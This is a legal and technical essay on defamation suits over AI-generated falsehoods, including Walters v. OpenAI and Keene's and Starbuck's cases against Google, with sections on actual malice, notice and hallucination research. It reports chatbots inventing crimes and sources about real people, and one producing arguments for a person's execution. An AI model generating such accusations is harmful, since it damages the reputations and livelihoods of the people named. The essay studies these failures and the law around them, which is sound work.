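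By that standard, the most effective warning Riehl received was ChatGPT's first reply, that it could not open the link, because it was true and specific to the task. ChatGPT then undercut that warning by answering yes when he asked whether it could read the document. OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that a reasonable reader would not take the output as fact if every later answer had repeated the limitation.

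Another defense is that users treat an answer as a tentative start to their research, useful even if some of it turns out to be wrong. Volokh calls this the "first stab" theory, and in *The First Stab Theory* (The Volokh Conspiracy) he describes it as perhaps the strongest argument for protecting developers. Riehl treated ChatGPT's answer as a first stab, and it did Walters no harm. Durkin rejected Google's version of the argument for AI Overviews because nothing in them suggested that readers needed to do more research. The theory fits a journalist with a deadline and a duty to check, but not the employer with 40 applicants, who does no research beyond the first answer.

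There is also a good policy reason to give warnings some weight. Crediting developers for them encourages openness about their products' faults, according to a June 2025 defense of the *Walters* ruling from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. But if a generic warning were enough to defeat every claim, a developer would gain nothing in court by producing a better one, such as a label beside an accusation to show that no source supports it.

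A warning may matter more at a later stage of the case. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that a prominent disclaimer will make it harder for a private plaintiff to prove causation and damages. If a customer testifies that she saw the notice, doubted the accusation and canceled for another reason, her testimony supports the developer's argument that the accusation didn't cause that loss. If she saw the notice but canceled because the accusation might be true, the developer will have trouble arguing that its warning prevented the harm.

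## Fault when no person wrote the words

In England, a plaintiff has nearly won once she shows that a false output is attributable to the developer, that it defamed her to other people and that it caused serious harm. The publisher can be liable however careful it was, unless it establishes a defense such as truth. American plaintiffs must also prove fault, though negligence is usually enough for private plaintiffs and recklessness for public figures. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) overstates this as a requirement to prove intent.

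In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing defamation liability without fault, at least when the statement concerns a public matter. The rules that followed assume that someone working for the defendant wrote or edited the statement. OpenAI's brief in the Walters case quotes Georgia's rule that actual malice depends on "what the writer knew when he wrote it". No person wrote ChatGPT's statement linking Walters to embezzlement, so there was no writer whose knowledge a court could examine.

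### Whose state of mind counts

The model's state of mind, if it has one, doesn't count toward fault. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2023) says in a footnote that AI doesn't act consciously or with purpose, even though words like "lie" and "hallucinate" suggest otherwise. Volokh gives a simpler legal reason on The Volokh Conspiracy, which is that the actual malice has to be the company's because the company is the defendant.

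A company knows things only through the people who work for it, and *New York Times v. Sullivan* limits whose knowledge counts. In 1960 the *Times* printed a full-page advertisement from supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that contained several errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of police, won $500,000 at trial. Stories in the newspaper's files contradicted the advertisement, but nobody had checked them. The Supreme Court held that these stories didn't prove the *Times* knew about the errors, because knowledge had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement, and that failing to check the files was negligence at most.

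In *Sullivan*, the New York Times had stories in its files that contradicted an advertisement it published, but the Court held that this did not show the Times knew the advertisement was false. A model's training text resembles those files. Google's software may have processed many accurate accounts of James Keene's life, and the AI Overviews about him linked to a Wikipedia page that did not support them. Under *Sullivan*, neither fact shows that anyone at Google knew the overviews were false.

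The rule can defeat a claim even when someone at the defendant knew the statement was false. In *Dongguk University v. Yale University* (2013), Yale had told reporters that a fax confirming a Korean professor's doctorate was a forgery, although a Yale administrator had sent it. Yale won because Dongguk couldn't show that the people who made the statements knew the fax was genuine. OpenAI cited *Dongguk* in its defense against Walters. Adams also cited it when she applied the same rule to Starbuck's claim, so Starbuck will eventually have to prove that particular people at Google acted with actual malice.

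It isn't obvious who those people are. A newspaper has a reporter and an editor for each article. A developer has engineers who trained the model, managers who decided to put its summaries above the search results, and staff who handle complaints, but none of them chose the sentence about Starbuck. OpenAI argued that no one at the company drafted or reviewed the output about Walters, or knew of it until he sued. It added in a footnote that a plaintiff challenging computer output is "highly unlikely" ever to prove actual malice.

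If OpenAI is right, a developer can protect itself by making sure nobody looks at what its software generates. It would be better to ask who had the authority to stop the statement, because that authority is also what makes an editor responsible for an article. Adams left room for this approach when she wouldn't rule out that Google's lawyers were among the people responsible for policing its AI, and she pointed out that a whole team creates and manages such a tool.

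### Knowing that models make mistakes

Walters did not tell OpenAI about the false output before suing, so he had to rely on what the company knew in general. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT to the public knowing it would hallucinate.

#### The negligence ruling

Georgia measures a publisher's care against the skill and experience normal in its profession, and a plaintiff usually needs an expert to explain what that is. Walters had no expert. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, testified that every major language model available to the public could hallucinate and that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem, including by training its models on human feedback. Walters didn't rebut this. Judge Cason wrote that Walters had offered no evidence of "what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have employed", as quoted on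 Eric Goldman's blog.

She also rejected the theory that a publisher is negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. She reasoned that this would be strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care, and that a developer could not operate a language model without being liable for every mistaken output.

Cason is right that knowing about errors in general can't be enough, since every newspaper knows that it will print some. But a plaintiff could argue more narrowly, for example, that a reasonable company would have kept its chatbot from answering questions about people's criminal records until it made fewer mistakes. A court would weigh that precaution's benefits against its burdens, as in ordinary negligence law, but Walters had no evidence to support such a claim. The ruling therefore settles little about what care requires. It also comes from a trial court, which had other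 sufficient grounds for ruling against Walters.

Judging OpenAI by its industry's standard has another weakness. Eric Goldman's blog suggests that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets the standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. Outside defamation, American courts don't let an industry define reasonable care entirely for itself. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but the judges held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can lag in adopting sensible precautions. A plaintiff with a good expert witness could argue that AI companies have lagged in the same way, although Georgia gives professional custom more weight in defamation cases.

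#### The actual malice ruling

Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, citing the 1.2 million listeners he claimed for each 15-minute segment of his show, and that he had not proved actual malice. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

The difference between general and particular knowledge is partly arithmetic. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chatbot gives 100 million answers about named people in a year and 10,000 of them contain an invented crime. The developer can be sure that the chatbot will falsely accuse someone that year. But the chance for any single answer is only 1 in 10,000, so nobody at the company would think that a particular answer was probably false.

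The result changes if the developer knows more about where the errors occur. Suppose all 10,000 inventions are among 15,000 answers that accuse someone of a crime without citing a source. Two-thirds of those accusations are false, and a developer that had measured this would know that its software's unsourced accusations were usually wrong. A plaintiff who obtained such test results in discovery would have a much better argument than Walters did. A judge might still require knowledge of the individual statement, and none of the rulings so far deals with such evidence.

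Cason wrote that OpenAI's warnings "negate any possibility" of a finding of actual malice, as quoted in *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations*. This makes sense for an error that nobody at the company knew about, because a company that tells users to check its answers is not pretending they are reliable. The reasoning would be weak if someone at OpenAI had known that the statement about Walters was false, since a newspaper can't print a story it knows to be untrue and rely on a notice that its articles sometimes contain errors.

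#### The case for protecting developers

White testified that checking the accuracy of each answer as it appears is not technically feasible, and that trying to do so would undercut the software's main benefit, which is writing something new within seconds. OpenAI's argument also concerns readers, because developers who had to pay for every error regardless of fault would have to decide which questions to stop answering.

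Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot reports fraud suits against contractors in 1,000 answers. It is right in 990 of them, and each of the other 10 costs the developer $50,000. The developer then pays an average of $500 an answer and earns perhaps a few cents. It would sensibly stop the chatbot from mentioning lawsuits against contractors, and 990 homeowners would lose a warning they needed. The *Sullivan* Court similarly worried that people who might have to prove every fact in court would hold back true criticism along with false.

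This is a strong argument against strict liability. It is weaker against negligence, because a developer that took reasonable precautions would owe nothing for the 10 errors. It is weaker still once someone at the company knows that a particular statement is false, since blocking one false claim about one contractor need not affect the 990 accurate answers.

Media law scholar Clay Calvert defends Cason's ruling in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). He argues that the ruling rewards warnings, and also encourages companies to reduce errors and journalists to verify chatbot output. A newspaper that printed the accusation against Walters without checking it would be at fault, and Walters would have better odds suing the newspaper than suing OpenAI.

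That works when a journalist relays the software's output to the public. Wolf River's customers allegedly read Google's summary themselves and canceled. They did nothing unlawful by believing it, as UK Human Rights Blog points out, so if Google is not at fault either, Wolf River has nobody to sue. The incentive to reduce errors may also be weaker than Calvert suggests, because a developer judged by its industry's standard only has to match its competitors.

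### Notice of a particular falsehood

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, taken from Volokh's 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, concedes that AI output should have as much First Amendment protection as the output of the *New York Times*. But the *Times* loses that protection when it publishes something it knows to be false. A developer seldom knows in advance what its software will generate about someone, but it does know once a victim has pointed out a specific false statement and shown that it is false. If the company then lets the software keep generating the statement, Volokh thinks a court could find actual malice.

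This argument does not depend on an employee having written the statement, because American bookstores and newsstands, like the newsagents in the Australian cases, can be liable for material they did not write if they have reason to know it is defamatory.

Chatbot companies are more vulnerable to this argument than publishers of printed newspapers. Courts assess actual malice at the moment of publication, so a complaint that arrives after a newspaper is printed can't show what the editor knew beforehand. Each chatbot answer is a new publication, so a complaint is relevant to what the company knew at the time of every later answer.

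#### Starbuck's letters

One of Adams's main reasons for distinguishing *Walters* was that all 22 statements in Starbuck's suit came after his lawyers' letters of July 31 and August 12, 2025. Neither side gave her the letters, so she didn't know which false statements they identified, if any. She held that Starbuck might be able to prove that the letters covered the same 22 statements, that they reached the people responsible for policing Google's AI, and that those people could have acted but did nothing.

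Each of those possibilities will be hard to prove. The first five statements date from August 14, two days after the second letter and two weeks after the first, and Google can argue that this was too little time to investigate and change a complicated product. That argument is weaker for the later statements, the last of which came more than nine weeks after the second letter. The letters also can't have identified an accusation that the software had not yet produced. The story about the shooting is the last of the 22 statements, so Starbuck would need to show that Google's software had produced it before August 12, or that the letters gave Google reason to expect something similar.

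Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority for requiring that in a complaint. A Google spokesperson said in response to the suit that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. If Google's staff believed that Starbuck had manipulated the software into producing the statements, that might explain why they did nothing, but it would not show that they thought the statements were true.

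Adams listed other circumstances that can support a finding of actual malice, including a refusal to retract and the fabrication of a story. She added that Google's AI allegedly fabricated its sources. This is the least convincing part of her analysis. Inventing a source is strong evidence of actual malice in a reporter because the reporter knows that the source doesn't exist. When software generates the name of an article that nobody wrote, that doesn't show that anyone at Google knew the article was fake. Starbuck also relies on a chatbot's statement that Google had designed it to be biased against him. Both Adams and Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, call this theory "sensational".

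#### Keene's complaints

Keene's case against Google may become a better test of the notice argument, because he alleges that Google admitted the error. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence for the FBI inside prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's conviction was later expunged. Apple TV turned his memoir about the experience into the series *Black Bird*.

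According to the court's summary of Keene's complaint, quoted by Reason, at least four AI Overviews made false statements about him between May 24 and June 27, 2025. Two described him as serving life without parole, one for "multiple convictions" and the other for the murders of three women. A third stated that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", and a fourth that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Hall, the man Keene informed on, is serving a life sentence at Butner, so the software had probably confused the two men. Family, friends and acquaintances saw the first two overviews.

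Keene complained to Google on May 27, May 31 and after June 27. He says Google apologized each time and blamed its AI. He sued in an Illinois state court, and the case moved to federal court in September 2025. A year later, Judge Durkin let his claims proceed over all the overviews except the one about drug trafficking, which was the closest to the truth.

Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026. Bot Mutiny describes its central theme as notice. The complaint alleges that Google failed for seventeen months to take reasonable steps to correct the misinformation, and that this failure shows actual malice. It also adds four statements from 2026. The table compares these four and the last of the 2025 statements with what Google's software had already produced.

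| Date | What the AI Overview allegedly stated | Closest earlier statement |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2025 | Life without parole in Butner | Life without parole, May 2025 |
| June 15, 2026 | Life without parole in Butner | The same claim, June 2025 |
| July 8, 2026 | "Successful drug/gun dealer" | Drug trafficking conviction, without guns |
| September 27, 2026 | "Former drug-dealing kingpin" | Drug trafficking conviction |
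| September 28, 2026 | Ten years, from 1996, for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | Drug trafficking conviction, without weapons |

The statement from June 2026 is the most damaging for Google. It repeats, nearly word for word, a claim that Keene had complained of a year earlier and was already suing over. Google's lawyers must have read his original complaint by then, because they had asked the judge to dismiss it.

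The other 2026 statements help him less. Being told that Keene is not serving a life sentence doesn't give anyone reason to think he never sold guns. "Kingpin" exaggerates a real drug conviction, and he did receive a ten-year sentence, even if the claim about weapons was false.

An apology is good evidence that someone at Google accepted that the early overviews were wrong, but it doesn't show what happened next. If the person who apologized took no further action, Keene can argue that Google knowingly let the false statements continue. If engineers tried to block the claim and it came back after a change to the system, they may have been careless, but they were not indifferent to the truth. Google's internal record of each complaint will therefore probably matter more than the apologies. Keene's legal complaint alleges a failure to take "reasonable steps", which describes negligence, but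 as a limited-purpose public figure he has to prove actual malice.

### What counts as a sufficient warning

A plaintiff who wants to rely on notice has to address three practical matters that Volokh's argument and the allegations in both lawsuits leave open.

#### Who has to receive it

Google argued that Starbuck's letters had gone to its legal department, not to the engineers responsible for the AI. Adams found no rule requiring a victim to contact the responsible people directly. Starbuck must eventually prove that those people acted with actual malice, but the warning may have reached them through someone else.

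This is sensible, because outsiders have no way of knowing which engineer can change an answer. But if the legal department never passed the letters on, Starbuck would have shown only that Google's lawyers knew. He would then need either to persuade the court that the lawyers were themselves responsible for the output or to explain why the engineers' ignorance shouldn't protect Google.

In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can be. The newspaper had accused a candidate for judge of misconduct without interviewing the witness most able to confirm or deny the story, or listening to a tape it had been given. The same principle might cover a developer that arranged its complaint system so that the people in charge of the model never heard about false accusations, but it would not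 cover one whose complaint system was merely slow and badly organized.

A private plaintiff who needs to prove only negligence is in a better position, because the "brought home" rule applies only to actual malice. The plaintiff can instead show that the company as a whole behaved unreasonably. When the Munich publishers emailed Google, it sent them to an online form. An American jury could treat that response as evidence of negligence without deciding which employee knew what.

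The warning also has to give someone a reason to believe it. People often deny true accusations, and a federal appeals court held in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977) that a bare denial doesn't oblige a newspaper to doubt its story. A contractor who did face a fraud suit has an incentive to tell Google that he didn't. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), another appeals court refused to make online services liable after notice, partly because they would be tempted to delete whatever anyone complained about. That objection is serious if any complaint can make a company liable, but weaker if the victim sends proof that an employee can check in a few minutes, such as court records or the cited web page.

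#### How similar the later statement must be

Unlike a newspaper reprinting an article, a model rarely repeats an accusation in the same words. Notice that covered only the exact text in a victim's screenshot would therefore be nearly useless.

The meaning of an accusation is a better guide to fault than its exact wording. A company that knows Keene is not serving a life sentence knows that any statement saying he is serving one is false, including one that adds a prison in North Carolina. Several accusations in Starbuck's list also recur in different words. Four of the 22 statements, dated August 15, 20, 21 and 27, put him at the Capitol riot. If his letters mentioned the riot, Google would find it hard to argue that the August 27 statement was unforeseeable.

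A new accusation against the same person is a harder case. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court defined reckless disregard as publishing a statement despite serious doubts about its truth, and added that a publisher may be reckless if there are obvious reasons to doubt its informant. An editor whose source had already made up five crimes by Starbuck would have obvious reasons to doubt a sixth. Starbuck could argue that Google was in that editor's position. Google would reply that the editor reads the sixth story before printing it, while no one at Google sees a new output before the user does. But someone at Google decides whether the software keeps answering questions about Starbuck's criminal record, and that person may have serious doubts about what it will say.

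#### Whether a warning carries over to the next model

Starbuck's first complaints were about Bard, which Google merged with Gemini in February 2024. Google argued that those complaints concerned an older product and different statements. Adams refused to disregard them, because the two products might share a design and Google had no binding authority for treating the complaints as irrelevant.

A complaint can inform a company that a statement is false and that its software is currently making that statement. Employees who learned that the statement is false still know this after the company replaces the model or renames the product. But a new model may not make the statement, and an old complaint doesn't show that anyone expected the new model to repeat the error.

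The Bard complaints are therefore weak evidence about Gemini. They concerned a supposed link to a white supremacist, not sexual assault or the riot. Keene's complaints should be stronger evidence, because he alleges that the same claim reappeared in the same product. Google may well have changed the model behind AI Overviews during those seventeen months, and it could argue that a new version brought back an error Google had already fixed. That argument would help Google against a charge of actual malice, but it could hurt Google against a private plaintiff, because a careful company might be expected to test each new model on the false statements the company already knows about.

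### Careless design as a basis for liability

A private plaintiff who did not warn the developer can still argue that it designed its product carelessly. Volokh supports this argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes design defects as a helpful analogy from product liability, the branch of law that deals with exploding tires and badly designed machines.

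In most states, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger at an acceptable cost. In a chatbot case, the plaintiff would name a precaution, such as having the software check that a quotation exists before displaying it, and try to prove that a reasonable developer would have included it. UK Human Rights Blog proposes having the software recheck its work automatically, because chatbots often find their own mistakes when a user asks them to check an answer. Such a claim avoids the objection that defeated Walters, because the developer is liable only if it left out a precaution it should have taken.

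Volokh uses product law to explain what negligence means in a defamation claim. Nina Brown, the Syracuse media law scholar, proposes in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) that plaintiffs sue the developer under product liability itself, because she thinks defamation's fault rules fit software badly. In a design claim, the plaintiff has to show what is wrong with the product but doesn't have to find a person at the company who knew about the statement.

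| Claim | What the plaintiff would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent publication | The developer took less care than a reasonable publisher | Proving what reasonable care is, usually with an expert |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger | Whether the text is a product, and whether lost reputation counts as an injury |
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its intended design, regardless of care | Amounts to strict liability for each false statement |

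Brown's proposal has to overcome the traditional rule that ideas and information are not products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. The proposal may fare better with chatbots because they are software as well as text. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go forward against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, insofar as the claims concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The classification is important because, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), treating a chatbot as a product subjects it to a well-developed and, some would say, highly punitive body of law.

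The Florida ruling doesn't help a defamed plaintiff much. The harm in a defamation case comes entirely from what the words mean, so the defect is hard to describe without mentioning the content. Product liability also generally covers physical injury and damaged property, not lost business. Negligence in defamation has long been an exception to the rule against recovering purely financial losses, which is a good reason to keep the claim in defamation.

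Public figures would gain least from bringing a design claim instead of a defamation claim. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the preacher Jerry Falwell sued over a crude parody, and the Supreme Court required actual malice even though the claim was for emotional distress, not defamation. Judges would probably also require it of a politician who sued over a "defective" sentence. For private plaintiffs, a design claim would require much the same evidence as a well-prepared negligence claim, so Brown's approach may change less than it first appears to.

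Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* suggests another reason for caution. Bambauer observes in the introduction that people have always given each other bad advice and wrong information on a very large scale, and that the internet forced courts to develop principles for dealing with it. Those principles usually don't hold careless speakers liable. Defamation is one of the exceptions, but a broad product claim could extend liability to every wrong answer that costs somebody money.

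### How much liability to expect

Volokh takes the drawbacks of his position seriously. According to the abstract of his article, liability could require judges and juries without technical training to decide which designs are feasible. He compares this to lawsuits over drugs, cars and surgery, where courts already make such decisions and people complain about the results. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he adds that allowing any claims will lead to many more, whether or not they are sound. He tentatively considers whether courts, legislatures or agencies should change the law for this reason.

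John Goldberg, a leading expert on tort law at Harvard, reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship. He found most of it persuasive but thinks developers face less danger than Volokh supposes. *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"* quotes his reasons at length. Goldberg thinks a private person has a strong claim if she can prove that an employer rejected her because of a false output. But if someone learns from a friend that a certain query produces a defamatory answer, and doesn't know whether anyone else has seen it, causation and damages will be hard to establish even if that person proves fault.

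Goldberg also expects politics to favor the developers. A hint of liability for internet companies in 1995 was enough to persuade Congress to enact Section 230, and he thinks a few rulings against AI companies could produce a similar statute. Courts and legislatures spent much of the twentieth century abolishing immunities from tort claims, but he believes they have since become comfortable granting them. He therefore fears too little liability more than too much.

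The cases so far fit Goldberg's view better than the fear of ruinous liability. Cason's ruling protects a developer that took industry-leading care and had no warning of the false statement, and a large share of false outputs arise under those conditions. Starbuck's and Keene's claims may survive because they kept complaining, but both are public figures with lawyers and an audience. A house painter won't know to complain if his customers read a false summary about him and never mention it. If he sues later, he will need an expert on software design, whose fee could easily exceed the income he lost.

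## Tracing and reproducing a false output

A plaintiff who accuses a developer of carelessness will eventually have to explain where the false statement came from. She might trace it to the text the model was trained on, to the computation that produced it, or to a decision by the developer that made such statements likely. Computer scientists have mostly studied the first two. Fault depends on what people did or knew, so a court will usually care most about the developer's decision, which a plaintiff can often prove without understanding the computation.

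An expert will usually begin by trying to make the software produce the statement again, which is harder than it sounds.

### Why the same question gets different answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

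Much of this variation comes from the random choice of each word. The model gives every possible next word a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature setting, *T*:

P(word *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

If only two words could follow "Murray was", and "charged" had a probability of 1 percent at a temperature of 1, its probability would fall to about 0.01 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and rise to about 9 percent at 2. The same model with the same prompt would then produce the accusation about once in 10,000 answers at the lower temperature and once in 11 at the higher one. Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring word, commercial servers sometimes return different answers to the same prompt, because small rounding differences can change which word scores highest when the scores are close.

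The form of the prompt can also affect whether a model invents a fact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a chat. The model continued with "Pickleball". When they asked about Batkin's sport in an ordinary chat, the reply was an apology and a statement that the model could find no record of him. This partly supports Google's complaint about developer tools, since a tool that lets users bypass the chat format may produce inventions that an app would not.

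Earlier messages in a chat also affect an answer, because the software includes them in the prompt. Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025) describes Bard producing arguments for his execution based on the false profile it had already generated. The same request in a new chat might have produced a refusal.

A search summary can also change because website owners edit their pages or the search engine retrieves different ones. The user's location, language or account history can affect the result. The developer can replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or add a filter without changing the product's name or telling anyone.

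Failing to reproduce a statement is weak evidence that the model never produced it. Particle News reports that Google could not replicate many of Starbuck's prompts in its consumer products. If an accusation appears in 2 percent of answers, there is a 36 percent chance that 50 fresh attempts will all miss it. A tester would need about 150 attempts to bring that chance below 5 percent, and they count only if the tester used the same model version and settings that produced the original statement.

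Google also pointed out that Gemma is an open model, separate from the Gemini app. That helps Google argue that fewer people read the output, since fewer ordinary people would have used Gemma. But anyone can download an open model, and a downloaded copy doesn't change. If Starbuck can identify the version, his expert can run it thousands of times without Google's help. He could test a Gemini version that Google has since replaced only if Google had kept a copy and a judge ordered access.

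### What a screenshot proves

A genuine screenshot proves that the software displayed certain words on one device at one time. It doesn't show how often the words appeared, what the developer's hidden instructions were, or which pages the software had copied into the prompt, and it may leave out the earlier conversation. Screenshots are also easy to forge, because anyone can edit a web page's text in a browser before taking one. A saved chat that opens from the company's servers is much better evidence.

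Mind Matters (2025) criticizes Google's argument that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the outputs as an attempt to blame the user for the chatbot's answers. The criticism is fair only if Starbuck asked neutral questions rather than coaxing the chatbot into making accusations, and his complaint omits most of the prompts that would show which he did.

The answer in a screenshot may also misstate its sources. According to Bot Mutiny, one overview about James Keene attributed his supposed life sentence to Wikipedia. Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every version of an article, so it is easy to check whether the article on Keene ever mentioned a life sentence. Most websites don't keep such copies, so a plaintiff should save the cited pages along with the answer.

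Comparing products helps a little in tracing a false output. When a woman asked Starbuck about his accusers, he showed her on his phone that other companies' chatbots did not repeat the claim. This suggests that the accusation wasn't in text that every developer had collected. But a single query to each chatbot could easily miss a claim that appears in 2 percent of answers.

### Searching the training text

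Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built a tool that searches the training text for an output's wording (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). The tool finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those made of the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Because the researchers sorted the data in advance, searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about four and a half seconds. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, the tool matched the birth date, birthplace and Eurovision win in a short biography of Celine Dion to training documents.

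Searching for the source documents would be useful when an output confuses two people. If an output merged two men named Battle, a search might match one man's career as an educator to one document and the other man's prison sentence to another, with no document containing both. That would be good evidence that the software had combined them, and it would weaken an argument under Section 230 that someone else had provided the accusation.

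A search that finds no match is weaker evidence, because a model can paraphrase its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the same tool on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents shared. If a model changed "indicted" to "criminally charged", a search could miss the source for the same reason.

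The tool also needs the complete training data. Most commercial developers keep that data secret, but a court can arrange access to it. In the *New York Times* copyright case, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on dedicated machines. In 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the experts' results.

Finding a training document that matches a false output doesn't prove that the document caused it, and Liu and colleagues warn users against interpreting retrieved documents that way. Influence functions come closer to the legal question because they estimate how an output would change if a training document had carried less weight or been absent. This is roughly the but-for test applied to one document. But influence functions require so much computation that Liu and colleagues call the method intractable for trillions of tokens.

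*TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark for methods of this kind. Researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, identify the facts it gets right only after that training, and check whether a method can find the abstracts that express those facts. The benchmark assumes that such a document exists. An invented accusation may not appear in any training document, and may instead stem from thousands of accurate news reports about other people's crimes. In that case, searching the training text will not find a single document responsible for the accusation.

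### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues offer the clearest general explanation of why models invent facts, in two parts. The first concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Unlike a rule of grammar, a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other examples. The researchers prove that, for such facts, a model that has had only its initial training will have an error rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appeared only once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20 percent of them wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. A contractor's history of lawsuits is probably a similar kind of fact, since nothing else about him reveals whether anyone has sued him.

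The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Developers compare their models on public tests, most of which award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right averages 0.3 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

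"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence level *t* in each test question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and a plaintiff suing the company over a later output would quote them. Their work shows that people at the company knew of a general cause of false outputs and a possible remedy. OpenAI would answer that the researchers blamed tests used across the field, and that the mathematics doesn't connect any decision at OpenAI to a particular accusation.

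A developer might also argue that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know", though hardly anyone would want to use it. A court doesn't have to resolve this disagreement, because it only needs to know whether the developer could reasonably have made its software decline one kind of question, such as whether a little-known person has a criminal record.

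Models differ widely in how often they invent content, which suggests that developers have some control over it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming requests that were impossible to satisfy, and the share of answers containing invented code ranged from 23 to 90 percent. Only one of 1,547 answers to solvable requests was a mistaken refusal. Some of the difference between models probably reflects their age and size, and findings about invented code may not apply to invented accusations of crime.

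How often a model invents an answer also varies with the type of fact. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with 15 types of question about made-up subjects, so the correct response was always to decline. Models invented more answers when a simple formula could link their internal representation of a subject to the fact requested, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. An expert who tests a chatbot on birthplaces may therefore learn little about how often it invents criminal convictions.

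### Signals inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They used "features", patterns of internal activity that researchers can associate with a concept. In an ordinary chat, features linked to being unable to answer were active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated other features that suppressed them, and the model answered. When the researchers activated those familiar-name features for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model assigned him a sport, such as chess.

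The model can also give a false answer without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he didn't write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that this error can occur when a model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person.

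That description could fit Walters, Starbuck and Keene, whose names appear in the news but whose lives are less thoroughly documented than Michael Jordan's. This is only a guess, because nobody has published a study of the models involved in their cases.

Later research on other models points in a similar direction. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models on questions that they could answer and questions that they could not. They measured the model's leaning before it produced any words:

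Δ = (score of the best opening for an answer) − (score of the best opening for "I don't know")

A positive Δ means that the model leans toward answering. On average, 27 percent of the unanswerable questions had a Δ of zero or more, ranging from 11 percent for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 41 percent for a small Gemma model. A median of 5.2 percent of a model's components were responsible for this leaning. Components in earlier layers shifted the model toward answering, and those in later layers often countered this too weakly to reverse it. Starbuck may find the 41 percent figure useful, but the models were small, the questions weren't about accusations, and he doesn't identify the Gemma model in his complaint.

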